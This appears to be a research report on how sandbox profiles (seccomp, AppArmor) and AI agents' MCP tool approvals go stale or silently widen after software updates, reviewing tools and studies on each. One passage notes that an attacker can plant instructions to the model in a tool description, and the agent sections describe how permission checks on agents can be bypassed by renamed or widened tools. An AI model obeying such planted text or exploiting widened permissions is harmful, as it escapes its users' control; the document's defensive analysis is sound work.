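Relearning only after a denial takes the least work, but it leaves users to discover the failures, and an excess permission never triggers it. Relearning whenever a library changes catches cases like the switch from `open` to `openat`, but not a new version of the program itself. Relearning with every image build covers both, because the image contains the program and its C library. Updates to the host's kernel, runc or libseccomp can still change the result without a new build.

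According to Kubernetes, recording profiles usually means integrating the operator into large automated build and test systems. After that, recording again takes mainly computing time, but a person still has to review the differences. A system that automatically accepts every new call avoids this review, but it also approves whatever the update does.

Figures for how many hours relearning takes, or how often administrators do it, are hard to find. SUSE, Red Hat and Kubernetes give none. The closest evidence is Novell's warning that collecting violations can take days or weeks, and Stephani's estimate that Emacs's hand-written filter might need changes a few times a year. Neither is a measurement, so they don't show whether relearning after every build would be practical for an organisation with hundreds of programs.

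### Introducing the new profile in stages

Kubernetes' *Enable seccomp for all workloads with a new v1.22 alpha feature* (2021) gives advice on gradually introducing a curated seccomp profile, the default one that comes with the software running the containers. Before this feature, containers without a profile of their own ran with no filter. Turning the filter on could break them much as an update does, and most of the steps work equally well for a learned profile.

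One way to relearn a broken profile is to run the updated program in a test environment, ideally with a test suite that covers all relevant code paths. Kubernetes suggests copying the profile and setting the copy's default action to log calls instead of returning an error. If the administrator does this with the old learned profile, the log will list the calls that the new version makes and the profile lacks, which would be false denials if the profile were enforced. The log won't list excess permissions. Kubernetes also warns that a machine's audit settings can keep some calls out of the log.

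Operators can then deploy the new version and its revised profile to part of the system. Kubernetes recommends replacing containers gradually and changing the default profile one node at a time while watching the logs for seccomp events. A program that receives 5% of the traffic reaches rare code paths more slowly than it would with all of it, so a short partial rollout can succeed even if the profile still lacks an entry the program will need later.

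During such a rollout, the old and new versions run side by side. If they share one profile, it has to allow what both need, so merging is the right choice for now, even for someone who wants to learn afresh. Merging is also right while the administrator may still want to return to the old version, because a new profile that allows only `openat` would cause another false denial when the old version calls `open`. The old entries should therefore stay until the rollout is complete, unless each version has its own profile.

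SUSE recommends backing up profiles so that administrators can restore them. Restoring a seccomp profile does not affect a container that is already running, because the filter is set when the container starts. Kubernetes' *KEP-2413* (2021), the design document for the new default, says that containers must restart before a rollback takes effect.

The document also lists signs that the filter is causing trouble. A container may exit with a reproducible "permission denied" error, or keep running while one of its features misbehaves. Only the first problem shows up in restart counts, so an administrator who watches nothing else could approve a profile under which the program runs but its log rotation fails.

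### Turning confinement off

All this takes more effort than removing the profile, which official instructions often mention as an option. Kubernetes offers "Unconfined", which means no seccomp filter, as a remedy for containers that fail under the default profile. Its design document also offers this remedy but recommends a custom profile instead. Ubuntu's documentation explains how to disable a single AppArmor profile and how to start the machine without AppArmor for testing.

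The change can be as small as one line. When the `clone3` problem broke a GitHub job, Weimer got it working by adding `options: --security-opt seccomp=unconfined` to the job's configuration. He then looked for the actual fault, but someone who only needs the job to pass has no reason to do so.

Berrangé found an earlier discussion suggesting that Docker's developers left this option out of `docker build` on purpose. He pointed out that an administrator can start Docker's background service with a different default profile. That keeps a filter in place, but the new default applies to every container without its own profile, and people using a service that someone else runs cannot change it.

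Turning confinement off can be reasonable for a test job on a machine that is deleted afterwards, because there may be little to protect and the alternative may be to stop testing. A company that turns it off on its database server loses protection where it is most likely to matter.

The remedies also differ in how long they last. Fedora's command for making the system permissive loses its effect at the next reboot. A line in a configuration file stays until someone deletes it, and they will see no error when an updated host or repaired profile makes it unnecessary. Kubernetes ran containers without a seccomp filter by default for years, and kept that default when it declared seccomp support stable in version 1.19, so that upgrades would not break existing programs.

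## Do better ways of generating profiles end the breakage?

A tool can generate a profile from test runs, the program's code or live traffic. Each method leaves different work to do after an update.

| Method | Source of the list | Work after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing under tests | System calls recorded while tests run | Run the tests again and write tests for new functions |
| Static analysis | The code of the program and its libraries | Analyse the code that changed |
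| Static analysis with checks at run time | The code, including the route by which each call reaches the kernel | Repeat the analysis and map the functions of the new library |
| Continuous learning | Live traffic | Build a copy of the new version that can detect attacks |

The developers of five such tools measured how short their profiles were and checked whether programs still ran under them. But they tested each profile only on the program version they had used to make it, so the evidence about updates is indirect.

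### Recording under more conditions

Repeating a recording takes little computing time. Wan and colleagues needed less than eleven minutes per container, so a company could run their procedure every time it builds an image. But their tests only fetched pages from nginx and the other web servers, so they would not cover an upload function added in a new version.

Their 30 use cases without a false denial would be weak evidence even if they had not overlapped with training. The two nginx cases were loading a page and requesting one that did not exist. Even if all 30 had been independent and absent from training, zero failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

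The method also works best for programs with a limited job. Python can make any system call, so a profile for Python in general would be too broad to be useful. Wan and colleagues instead recorded Python running Django, a framework for websites.

BEACON, the tool that Kang and colleagues built, records each container under many different conditions:

1. It starts the container with various Docker options. For options that take a number, it tries different values, in larger steps when few new operations appear and smaller steps when many do.
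2. It sends requests to the container. The eight workloads for databases include reads, updates, very long records and 500 clients at once.
3. A monitor in the kernel records system calls and capabilities, which are the separate privileges into which Linux divides the administrator's power.
4. BEACON allows every operation that occurred under all conditions and blocks those that never occurred. Two scores guide its decision about the rest.

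The functionality score is the share of recorded conditions for which the profile allows everything the container did. The security score is 1 − s/10, where s is the highest severity rating (from 0 to 10) of any known kernel vulnerability associated with an allowed operation. Users choose how to balance the two. In one test that put security first, Kang and colleagues set a target functionality score of only 0.25.

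Neither score predicts how well a profile will work after an update. Suppose a profile covers all ten conditions recorded for version 1, which gives it a functionality score of 1. If version 2 makes one unlisted call every time it starts, the profile would score 0 for it. But the stored score stays at 1 until someone records the new version.

Recording ten conditions for five minutes each takes 50 minutes per container, and all ten must be recorded again after an update. BEACON saves some of this time by combining recordings. If it has recorded an option and a workload separately, it assumes that using them together requires exactly the operations in both recordings. Kang and colleagues checked this on 384 pairings of containers and conditions. The combined list was exactly right in 62.5% of them and had one extra system call in the rest. The shortcut works only within a single version, because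 recordings of version 1 cannot include operations that only version 2 performs.

### How much does configuration matter?

BEACON's results for Redis and nginx show how much a profile can vary without any update. Redis needed five additional system calls for ordinary reads and writes and for the `--init` option, and three more (`writev`, `shutdown` and `sync_file_range`) when clients wrote data in bulk, for a total of eight with the same image.

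When Kang and colleagues gave the nginx container direct access to the host's network, nginx needed an additional capability, `NET_BIND_SERVICE`, to use port numbers below 1024. Without it, the `bind` system call fails on those ports with a permission error even if the seccomp filter allows `bind`, so comparing lists of system calls would not reveal the problem.

The Loupe study also found eight new calls when it ran nginx with versions of glibc 17 years apart, as many as three changes of settings and workload added to Redis. The comparison is rough, because the programs differ and the study used one old release of nginx throughout. But it suggests that recording containers under the wrong settings could cause as many false denials as never relearning profiles after library updates.

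Redis may be an extreme example. Kang and colleagues report average increases in system calls of 11% from Docker options and 22% from workloads, but each average comes from 15 images selected for that test. Docker options added at least 5% more system calls in 85 of the full set of 167 images. Different workloads did so in 28 of the 71 images tested, so most of those images varied little with workload.

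Updates are also hard to separate from configuration changes in practice, because a new release may change default settings, and administrators often change other settings when they install it.

### Reading system calls from the code

Static analysis determines which system calls a program could make without running it. Canella, Werner and colleagues (2020), in *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications*, present a tool called Chestnut that does this from source code or from finished program files. With a finished file, it works roughly as follows:

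1. Chestnut finds every instruction that makes a system call. The call's number is in a processor register, so the tool steps backwards through the code until it finds where that number came from.
2. It works out which functions can call which others.
3. It collects the system calls that the program can reach through its own functions and those of its libraries.
4. It uses this list to set up a seccomp filter before the program starts.

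Without step 2, Chestnut's filter would allow nearly every system call, because the C library contains code for almost all of them.

Indirect calls are the hard part. A program can store a function's address in a variable and later call whichever function the variable points to. When Chestnut works from source code, it treats such a call as able to reach any function whose address the program uses and whose parameter types match. `read` and `write` have matching types, so a program that uses one may also get permission for the other.

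After an update, Chestnut can analyse the new code without any test requests. Analysing the C library took about 45 seconds, and Chestnut can reuse the result for every program that loads it. Individual programs took from a few seconds to about eleven minutes for the video tool FFmpeg. But someone has to rerun the analysis after an update, because Chestnut saves its list of allowed system calls with the program, and that list doesn't change when a distribution later updates glibc.

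Static analysis can also find fallbacks that a recording misses. For example, a complete analysis of glibc 2.33 would list both `faccessat2` and the older `faccessat`, regardless of which the current kernel supports.

Confine, which Ghavamnia and colleagues presented in 2020, does similar work for containers. According to Kang and colleagues, it identifies the programs in a container and the library functions they import, translates those functions into system calls, and adds any calls the programs make directly. Kang and colleagues compared Confine with BEACON on 54 images. In about 80% of them, BEACON's profile allowed at least 100 fewer system calls than Confine's.

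### Slack against updates

The extra entries in a static list make it less likely to break after an update, but they are also excess permissions. Canella and colleagues measured how many system calls Chestnut allowed and how many of those calls the programs made during tests. The table gives their results for five of the 18 programs, analysed as compiled files.

| Program | Calls allowed | Allowed calls seen in tests | Share of list not seen in tests | Calls the analysis missed |
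|---|---|---|---|---|
| nginx | 106 | 51 | 52% | 4 |
| Redis | 93 | 42 | 55% | 3 |
| SQLite | 102 | 72 | 29% | 13 |
| Git | 85 | 42 | 51% | 2 |
| mutool (a PDF tool) | 69 | 15 | 78% | 0 |

Some of the unseen calls may still be necessary. The Redis test suite, for example, ran 77% of the program's lines, and the rest may need calls that the tests never triggered.

If an update made nginx use one more system call, picked at random from those it did not make in the tests, this slack would cover it 19% of the time. The kernel in the study had 349 system calls, and nginx made 55 of them in the tests, including the four that the analysis missed. Its profile allowed 55 of the other 294.

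The system calls that updates introduce are not random, so the real figure could be much higher or lower. Slack is more likely to help when glibc switches between two long-established calls, because the old library may already contain code for both. It cannot help with a call that did not exist at the time of the analysis. For example, an analysis of glibc 2.32 finds no `faccessat2`, however many other calls it allows.

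The system call `madvise`, which tells the kernel how a program expects to use its memory, shows how allowing calls a program doesn't need can weaken security. Attackers can use it to exploit Dirty COW, a kernel vulnerability that lets them change files they only have permission to read. When Kang and colleagues tried this attack from inside a container, it succeeded under Confine's profile, which allowed `madvise`, and failed under BEACON's, which did not. BEACON blocked the call in 22 of 71 containers because those containers had never made it in any recording. If an update gave one of those 22 a legitimate use for `madvise`, Confine's profile would allow the call, and BEACON's would wrongly deny it.

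### What static analysis misses

Static analysis usually lists too many calls, but the last column of the table shows that it can also miss necessary ones. Canella and colleagues attribute the missing calls to edge cases that their prototype does not handle. They added these calls by recording the programs as they ran, so even static analysis benefited from a workload.

Some omissions are harder to avoid. A program may load a plugin or video decoder while running, and the analysis cannot include a library if nobody knows which one the program will load. An update to a plugin can therefore require new system calls even if the main program and all its usual libraries stay the same.

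Programs that start other programs have a similar problem, because a child process inherits its parent's seccomp filter and cannot loosen it. Two Git commands, `git diff` and `git log`, failed under Chestnut until a recording added the missing system calls. Git can start a separate program to display its output one page at a time, and an update to that program alone may leave Git's profile outdated.

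The analysis tool can also be wrong. Canella and colleagues ran sysfilter, a competing tool, on a build of Redis with all its libraries included. In its default mode, sysfilter found only 12 system calls, although their tests had shown Redis using at least 35. It had wrongly removed the program's main function, and everything reachable only from there, as unused. sysfilter's developers require a different kind of build, so this may not happen when people use the tool as intended. The error is still a good reason for a company to test a new static profile before enforcing it.

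### Checking how a program reached the kernel

sysverify, the tool in Zhan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*, keeps the long static list but adds a check at run time. Zhan and colleagues analysed 100 Linux programs. Their profiles allowed 87 system calls on average, of which 39 depended on indirect calls in the library. None of the programs made any of those 39 during the tests.

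sysverify does not remove these suspicious calls from the list, because a program might need them one day. When the program makes one for the first time, a kernel module does the following:

1. It reads the program's stack, the area of memory that records which functions are waiting for others to finish.
2. It works out which library functions led to the system call.
3. It compares this route with those found by the static analysis.
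4. If the route matches, it allows the call and does not check it again. Otherwise, it refuses the call.

An attacker who jumps straight to a system call usually leaves a different trail on the stack. In a stricter mode, sysverify also checks every call that did not appear in 100 earlier runs of the program. On average, those runs contained only 14 of the 87 allowed calls. In tests, MySQL made seven calls that needed checking. All the programs ran correctly, and the checks added about 1% to their running time.

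This means an update can break the profile in another way. The prototype uses the function addresses from one compiled copy of glibc 2.31. In a new build, functions move and may call one another in a different order. If the administrator keeps the old map, sysverify may not recognise a legitimate route and could block a call that is on the list. The program could then fail after an update even though it needs the same system calls as before.

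Zhan and colleagues also suggest that administrators compile their own version of the library, so that attackers cannot predict where its functions are. Administrators would then have to compile and analyse each glibc security fix before installing it. The kernel module may also need work when the kernel changes.

### Learning from live traffic

With the methods above, someone has to notice an update and make a new profile. *Timeloops* (Pancholi, Kellas and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that extends the profile while the program is serving users. The system was designed for microservices, small programs that together make up an application and that developers change often.

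Timeloops has to decide whether an unlisted system call is legitimate. It does so with a second copy of the program, compiled with AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors such as writing past the end of a buffer. Tools of this type can slow programs down by 70% to 300%, so Timeloops runs the protected copy only when it needs a decision:

1. The normal copy makes a call that is not on its list, and the kernel kills it.
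2. A separate controller starts the protected copy with the same list.
3. The client has received no answer, so it sends its request again.
4. If the protected copy reaches an unlisted call without a memory error, the controller adds the call to the list.
5. If AddressSanitizer detects a memory error first, the controller leaves the list unchanged and raises an alarm.
6. The controller starts the normal copy again.

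Timeloops does not check whether anyone has installed an update. It treats a memory error as the sign of an attack and otherwise assumes that the new call is legitimate. This can go wrong in both directions:

| Reason for the unlisted call | Memory error detected? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The updated program works normally | No | Timeloops correctly allows the call |
| An attacker exploits a buffer overflow | Yes | Timeloops correctly refuses the call |
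| An attacker exploits a misconfiguration | No | Timeloops wrongly allows the call |
| The updated program has a memory bug that no attacker is using | Yes | Timeloops wrongly refuses the call |

The last row is an inference from the fact that AddressSanitizer stops a program at an error whether or not an attacker caused it. Malicious code in the update belongs in the third row, because both copies would contain it and it could make new system calls without corrupting memory.

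Pancholi and colleagues acknowledge that Timeloops can catch only the attacks that its protected copy detects. They suggest adding a list of calls it must never allow, taken from Docker's default profile or from static analysis. That would limit the damage, but this list can become outdated too. If an update needs a call that the old analysis ruled out, Timeloops will keep blocking it until someone repeats the analysis.

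Pancholi and colleagues tested four applications: a Python website, an nginx server with PHP, and two benchmark applications modelled on a social network and a media streaming service. On average, sysfilter's profiles for these applications were 32.7% longer than Timeloops' profiles. In separate tests, Timeloops stopped attacks on a deliberately vulnerable web server and on an old nginx flaw. The first requests were very slow because each new call could require stopping and restarting containers. After that, the average response time was close to that of an unprotected program.

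In each performance test, Timeloops started with an empty list, so every system call was new to it. Of these evaluations, these tests come closest to simulating an update, and in one respect they are harder, because an update usually adds only a few calls. But they do not show what happens when the program changes while an old list is in force. The company would have to build a new protected copy along with each new version. If it updated only the normal copy, the protected copy might never make the new call, and Timeloops would not learn it. The kernel would then kill the normal copy repeatedly.

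Timeloops also works only if clients repeat failed requests and the kernel can safely kill the program in the middle of a request. In the benchmark applications, each machine learned its own list. After an update, every machine might therefore have to go through the slow phase, unless administrators copied a finished list from one machine to the others.

Its lists only grow, so old permissions accumulate as they do when administrators merge recordings. Pancholi and colleagues left "policy forgetting" to future work.

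### No test on a later version

In the longest of these tests, Canella and colleagues ran a real website on nginx for six months with a profile generated by Chestnut. The server handled around 100,000 requests, or roughly 550 a day, without a blocked system call. This is good evidence that a static profile can work for a long time if the program stays the same. But they had built nginx as a single file with its C library included, so an update to the server's own C library could not have affected it. They do not report replacing that file with a newer version.

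Four other evaluations did not test profiles after a software update. Wan and colleagues kept each container at a fixed version. Kang and colleagues varied settings and workloads, but not releases. Zhan and colleagues used one build of glibc, and Pancholi and colleagues did not update their services during the tests. Neither Kang's paper nor Zhan's mentions a test on a later version when describing Confine.

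These tools can therefore reduce the work of making a new profile, but nobody has shown how often their old profiles fail after an update or how much the extra permissions in a static list help. With Wan and colleagues' method, the basic experiment would take little computing time. A researcher could record one release of a container, enforce the resulting profile on the next release, and run the same tests on both. Any call blocked only in the newer release would be a false denial due to the update. A fresh recording of that release would show which old permissions its tests no longer use. If each recording takes less than eleven minutes, recording both releases in 100 pairs would take less than 37 hours of computing time.

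## What happens to an agent's permissions when its tools are updated?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and acts through tools, such as functions that read files or run shell commands. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP server gives each tool a definition with a name, a description and an input schema that lists the arguments the tool accepts. Once the user approves a tool in the client (the program that runs the agent), the agent can call it. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) describes the servers as ordinary software packages with new releases every few days. A server can also announce a changed list of tools in the middle of a session.

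Approvals usually depend on the tool's name. The code editor VS Code, for example, stores them under an identifier derived from the name, and permission rules in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code also match tool names. If a user has allowed `read_file` and an update changes what it does, the approval therefore still applies.

System call numbers are more stable than tool names. Kernel developers give a new call a new number and keep the meaning of old numbers, so after an update an old allowlist mostly blocks too much. (`io_uring` is an exception, because it can gain operations without gaining a number.) Tool names have no comparable protection. A server's developers can add arguments, change a default or rewrite the code behind a name, and the old permission then covers the new behaviour. The permission can therefore come to allow more than it did when the user granted it, without a new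 approval. This silent widening causes no error that would prompt anyone to investigate.

People granted the permissions in this section by approving tools or writing rules, but permissions learned from recorded runs would have some of the same problems. Suppose a company recorded an agent for a month and then allowed every tool it had called. The list would contain only tool names, so an update could silently widen what it permits in the same way. If the company also recorded the arguments and allowed only those it had seen, an update that added a new argument would cause false denials until someone relearned the list.

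### Renamed tools

If a developer renames a tool from `delete_branch` to `remove_branch`, rules for the old name stop matching. An agent that relied on an allow rule loses the tool, while one restricted by a deny rule may gain a tool the user had forbidden, much as a denylist lets through a new system call. If the client asks about tools that have no rule, the user can refuse again, but if it allows them by default, the user may never find out that the agent has access.

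Developers can keep the old name as an alias, but this helps only if the permission check also accepts aliases. GitLab's *MCP server*, a bug report from the code-hosting platform, describes a case where the check did not. GitLab had renamed `gitlab_search` to `search` and `gitlab_merge_request_search` to `list_merge_requests`. Calls to the old names still worked, but GitLab also stores a list of permitted tools with each agent. Before the agent starts, GitLab removes from that list any name that is not on its list of current tools, which contains only the new names.

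Agents saved before the renaming therefore lost these tools, with no error or warning. The report proposes translating old names before comparing the lists. It also notes that the list of pre-approved tools grows when a read-only tool gains an alias. GitLab's developers put fixed copies of the expected list in the tests so that they fail whenever the list changes and a developer has to look at the difference.

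GitHub's MCP server also uses aliases. GitHub's *Tool Renaming Guide* explains that an old tool name in a user's configuration would normally cause an error, so the server silently translates it into the new one. This is harmless if only the name has changed, but GitHub has also been merging tools. In October, GitHub (2025) announced that it had combined its pull request tools into "fewer, more powerful tools", and two weeks later it announced further mergers (GitHub, 2025). In December, GitHub (2025) proposed aliases for individual tools that it was replacing in GitHub Actions, its automation service.

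When an alias redirects a narrow tool to a merged one, a user who had enabled one function may get several. How much this matters depends on which functions GitHub combined. The agent still can't do anything that the user's GitHub account doesn't permit.

A Claude Code update renamed the tool that starts subagents from `Task` to `Agent`. It also replaced the to-do list tool, `TodoWrite`, with several tools whose names begin with `Task`, such as `TaskCreate`. *compat* (pufit, 2026) repaired a chat interface called Nerve after the update. The repair concerned Nerve's display, not its permissions. But in a client that matches tool names by prefix, a rule written for `Task` to control subagents would now control the to-do list tools, and no rule would cover subagents.

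Anthropic reserved the server name "Claude Browser" before renaming part of its desktop program. This presumably prevents a user's own server from already having that name, with permissions attached to it, when the new name takes effect.

### Updates to the agent program

The client also interprets the user's rules, so an update to the client can change what they cover even if every tool stays the same. Claude Code's changelog for November 2026 lists changes in both directions (Anthropic (2026)):

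- Mods, which are add-ons that Claude can write during a session, can now call tools without a permission prompt, even if the user has a rule that requires one. Deny rules still apply.
- In one mode of Anthropic's gateway for organisations, the lists of MCP servers from all matching policies now add up. A gateway already in this mode "serves more after the upgrade".
- A rule that denies every shell command now also stops the Monitor tool from watching a network connection.
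- Copying a file with `/bin/cp` now gets the same path checks as copying it with `cp`.

The first two changes widen existing permissions, and the other two narrow them. Anthropic announced all four, but announcing a change in a changelog does not mean users have approved it, and users who install updates automatically may not read the entry.

More precise permission rules depend on more names staying the same. Since June 2026, deny and ask rules in Claude Code can refer to a tool's arguments as well as its name. For example, `Agent(model:opus)` matches requests to start a subagent with the Opus model (Anthropic, 2026). If an update renamed the `model` argument, a deny rule like this would presumably stop matching, even if the tool kept its name.

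### New arguments under an old name

Desktop Commander is an MCP server with a tool called `execute_command`. In version 0.1.34, the tool accepted only a command and a time limit, and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` argument, which accepts any text and selects the program that interprets the command. All old calls still worked, but a user may have restricted the commands with one shell in mind, and those restrictions no longer determine what can run once the agent can choose a different shell.

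Ameur and colleagues say that an argument carries authority if its value can change what a tool acts on, where it sends data, on whose behalf it acts or how it runs. The arguments `shell` and `webhookUrl` (an address to send data to) carry authority, but an argument that limits the number of search results does not.

They distinguish two questions about an update. Let S be the old schema, S′ the new one, and [S] the set of calls that S accepts.

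- The update is backward compatible if [S] ⊆ [S′], meaning that every old call is still valid.
- The update does not widen the permission if the arguments that carry authority can take only combinations of values that they could already take under S.

Software developers usually care whether old calls still work after an update, but an update that keeps them working can still give an agent new power. For example, the old schema for `execute_command` did not allow a `shell` argument, while the new one makes it optional and accepts any text. If an update instead makes an optional argument required, some old calls fail, but the agent gains no new power.

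If a call omits an argument, the tool uses the schema's default or, if there is none, a value set by the server. Changing the default can therefore widen a permission even though the list of accepted calls stays the same. Making a required argument optional can also widen a permission, because the server may fill in a value that the user's rules would have refused.

A server can also widen a tool in two steps. One release starts to accept fields that the schema doesn't list, and the next gives one of these fields a name and a purpose. The second release accepts no call that the first would have rejected, so a check made only then misses the change. To catch it, the client has to ask for approval at the first release.

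### How common is it?

To find real examples, Ameur and colleagues installed old releases of MCP servers and requested the list of tools from each. They obtained 604 releases of 39 servers, dating from between January 2025 and September 2026. They compared successive releases and found 1,197 cases in which a tool's input schema had changed. Of these changes, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of those widened at least one argument or let the tool accept undeclared fields.

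Most of the widened arguments don't carry authority. A program that searched for suspicious argument names flagged 84 of the compatible changes. Two of the authors labelled 176 arguments separately, without seeing the program's results, and the third settled their 29 disagreements. They confirmed 66 of the 84 changes and found ten that the program had missed, so at least 76 changes added or widened an argument that carries authority. The program missed `saveScript`, for example, which contains none of the words it searched for.

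These 76 changes are good evidence that the problem exists, but much weaker evidence of how common it is, because a few servers account for most of them. All 84 flagged changes came from six third-party servers, and two of those servers accounted for 62. One of the two, which automates mobile devices, had added two file-path arguments to 37 tools. When Ameur and colleagues repeatedly resampled their servers, the flagged share of compatible changes ranged from 3.5% to 25.2%.

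Ameur and colleagues tested MCP's official reference servers and 15 of the most downloaded third-party servers that run on the user's machine, with at most 20 releases of each. They left out servers that agents reach over the web and those that need a real login. Because of these limits, and because the servers weren't a random sample, the researchers don't present their results as a rate for MCP servers in general.

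They also examined how eight MCP products, as of the end of September 2026, handled a tool that had been changed to allow more than before. To test the products they could run, they built a server whose `read_file` tool changed during a session. The new version of the tool dropped a restriction on which files the agent could read and gained a `webhookUrl` argument, but kept the same name and description.

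| Product | Evidence | After an approved tool's schema widens |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's TypeScript and Python libraries | Tests and source code | They send the widened call |
| Vercel's AI library | Tests and source code | It sends the call by default; an optional check reports any change |
| VS Code | Source code | The approval remains valid |
| Claude Code | Documentation | Its rules continue to match the tool's name |
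| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Documentation | Unknown |
| The security scanner mcp-scan | Tests and source code | No warning, because it compared only descriptions |

None of the six products whose behaviour could be determined prompted for a new approval. This is a less serious fault in the three libraries than in the finished applications, because a developer who uses a library can add a check. The entry for Claude Code is based only on documentation, and the program may behave differently.

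### When should the client ask again?

The simplest protection is pinning, which ties an approval to one exact version or definition, so that any change requires a new approval. ETDI, which Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed in 2025, works this way and signs each version of a tool's definition. But if a client asks for approval after every corrected spelling mistake, users learn to click "yes" without checking what changed.

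Ameur and colleagues propose that the client keep an approval only if it can confirm that the new schema gives the agent no additional authority. When a server changes a tool, the client follows roughly these steps:

1. If the command that starts the server or the server's reported name has changed, the client suspends the tool and asks the user.
2. If the server no longer describes the tool as read-only, or now describes it as destructive, the client asks.
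3. If the input schema is the same, the client keeps the approval, even if the description has changed.
4. If the old schema makes arguments depend on one another, the client asks, because it cannot check them separately.
5. The client compares each argument with its old version. It asks if an argument has appeared where the tool used to reject unknown fields, has become optional or has a new default. It also asks if the tool has started to accept undeclared fields.
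6. The client asks unless it can confirm that each argument accepts only values it accepted before.
7. Otherwise, it keeps the approval and stores the new schema for the next comparison.

By default, the client treats every argument as if it carried authority, so a server's developers cannot hide a dangerous argument behind a harmless name. An administrator can reduce the number of questions by marking some arguments as harmless in advance.

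The table shows how many new approvals the 604 releases would have required for tools that users had already approved.

| When the client asks | New approvals | Compatible widenings accepted without asking |
|---|---|---|
| After any change to the definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| After any change to the input schema | 1,197 | 0 |
| Under the proposed rule | 645 | 0 |
| Only if some old calls no longer work | 617 | 412 |

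The last two policies produce almost the same number of questions, but mostly about different updates. A client that checks only compatibility asks about every update that breaks old calls, including those that only remove options. Under the proposed rule, the client accepts many of those and asks about the 412 widenings instead.

Pinning whole definitions produces many questions for the user, largely because descriptions change often. Of the 2,004 questions, 807 concern only a description or title. Ignoring these changes saves work but is risky because an attacker can put instructions to the model in a description, and the proposed rule does not check for them. A server could also change its behaviour in the same release as a harmless edit to the description. Pinning would at least prompt the user to review that release, although the definition would not show the dangerous part.

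Even the lower figure is high for someone who uses many servers. A user with all 39 would have answered about 31 of these questions a month, plus about 43 that every policy requires for approving new tools. Most of the 645 questions came from third-party servers, which caused 605 across 228 updates, compared with 40 across 337 updates for official servers. Ameur and colleagues concede that this many questions still invites people to approve without reading. They have not tested the rule on users, so nobody knows how many of the questions people would consider unnecessary.

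The rule is also hard to program correctly. An earlier version wrongly accepted 27 of the 330 widenings in a set of 600 artificial schema changes. In 24 of these, an argument that was required or had a default had disappeared, leaving the server free to choose its value. The corrected version missed none of them, and none of the 333 widenings in a second set, but the same generator produced both sets. The rule was also tested on six real updates, including ones involving Desktop Commander's `shell` and the `webhookUrl` of the web-scraping server Firecrawl. It suspended all six, while a client that checked only compatibility would have accepted them.

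ToolContractGate checks each call, rather than each update, against a stored contract that specifies, among other things, the permitted version, tool name, arguments and side effects (Gupta, 2026, *ToolContractGate*). Its shadow mode, like AppArmor's complain mode, lets every call through and records what it would have blocked. In 45 constructed cases, it flagged all 35 unsafe calls and allowed all ten safe ones. Since Gupta designed the cases to exercise the checks, this mainly shows that the program works as intended. As Gupta points out, a tool can keep its name, schema and read-only label while the code behind it starts writing data, and ToolContractGate would then allow the call.

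### The same call with a different effect

Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, studied what happens when a server changes after a model writes a call but before the server carries it out. The delay can be long if a person has to approve the call. An MCP call normally contains the tool's name and arguments, but not the version of the server the model wrote the call for.

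Their main example is GitHub's MCP server. Version 1.4.0, which GitHub (2026) published on 17 June 2026, makes a new repository private unless the call says otherwise. Version 1.3.0 makes it public. This can go wrong as follows:

1. The model reads the definition from version 1.4. The user wants a private repository, so the model correctly leaves out the `private` argument.
2. While the call waits for approval, an administrator returns the server to version 1.3.
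3. The user approves the call.
4. Version 1.3 receives the same call and requests a public repository.

The call is valid under both versions, and neither the model nor the user has made a mistake. Kim and Kang confirmed the two effects with the original server code, recording its requests locally to avoid creating real repositories. They also ran old and new copies of the server behind one address, as companies do during a gradual update. Whenever a call based on the new definition reached an old copy, the server requested a public repository. A call that explicitly set `private` to true was safe on either version.

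Another test used an invented tool with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the permission system of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model left out the recipient because the tool's definition specified a safe default. The researchers changed that default while the call was waiting for permission, and the server sent a notice of the change. All 12 calls held this way still took effect with the new default.

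GitHub's new default is visible in the definition, but the changes in two of their other examples are not. A reference server for the version-control system Git treated one argument as a command option and created a file, until a later release rejected that argument. The database server DBHub changed data in read-only mode until a later release corrected the fault. The relevant parts of the definitions were the same before and after both corrections, so a client that compared definitions would have found no difference. The rule proposed by Ameur and colleagues would therefore fail in such cases, as would ETDI if it relied on the definition alone.

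In the GitHub, Git and DBHub examples, the newer release is safer. Installing it would have narrowed what the agent could do, and the danger came from running an older release after the model had seen the newer definition. In the test with the invented tool, by contrast, the new version had the unsafe default. This test shows that an update can widen permissions by the same mechanism, but not how often developers publish such updates.

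Under one proposal, the client stores the exact server version with each call. The administrator can approve one successor version in advance, but the server may use it for that call only if an analysis of the successor's source code shows that the call would stay within its approved effects, and only after the old version has finished its work and shut down. A successor approved later applies only to new calls.

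One test compared the proposed method with simpler policies on six calls that were written for version 1.4, but only version 1.3 was available to run them. Three calls explicitly requested a private repository, and three omitted the setting. Pinning the version stopped all six, so the user would have had to approve them all again. Accepting version 1.3 for every call completed all six but would have made three repositories public. The proposed method completed the three explicit calls and stopped the other three.

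This saves approvals, but someone has to do a careful analysis first. Kim and Kang wrote separate analysis profiles for four server functions. The profiles worked unchanged on 29 of 32 releases, but the other three had reorganised their code so much that a person had to review them. The guarantee also depends on whether a profile includes every effect that matters. The analysis is impossible without the server's source code.

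### Testing what a tool does

If the definition reveals nothing and the source code is unavailable, the client can still call the tool and check its responses. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this. When someone first approves a tool, ProbeID sends it up to 512 test inputs and stores the responses. It removes details that constantly change, such as timestamps and request numbers. Before the agent uses the tool later, ProbeID sends a selection of the same inputs and compares the responses with the stored ones. If they differ too much, it refuses the tool.

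The developers first checked how stable real tools are. They installed 16 MCP servers at fixed versions, recorded the responses of 59 tools, and repeated the same requests 11 times over 11 weeks. The responses of seven tools changed by more than their normal variation, although the recorded version of every server stayed the same:

- Three tools came from a weather service, and their responses changed with the weather.
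- A tool that recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation drifted gradually. After one day its responses differed slightly from the originals, and after 55 days the difference reached the maximum of the scale. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the online service behind the tool but did not find the exact cause.
- Three tools returned different error messages after a reinstallation. Their servers had the same version numbers as before, but depended on a library for which the installer could choose between two major versions.

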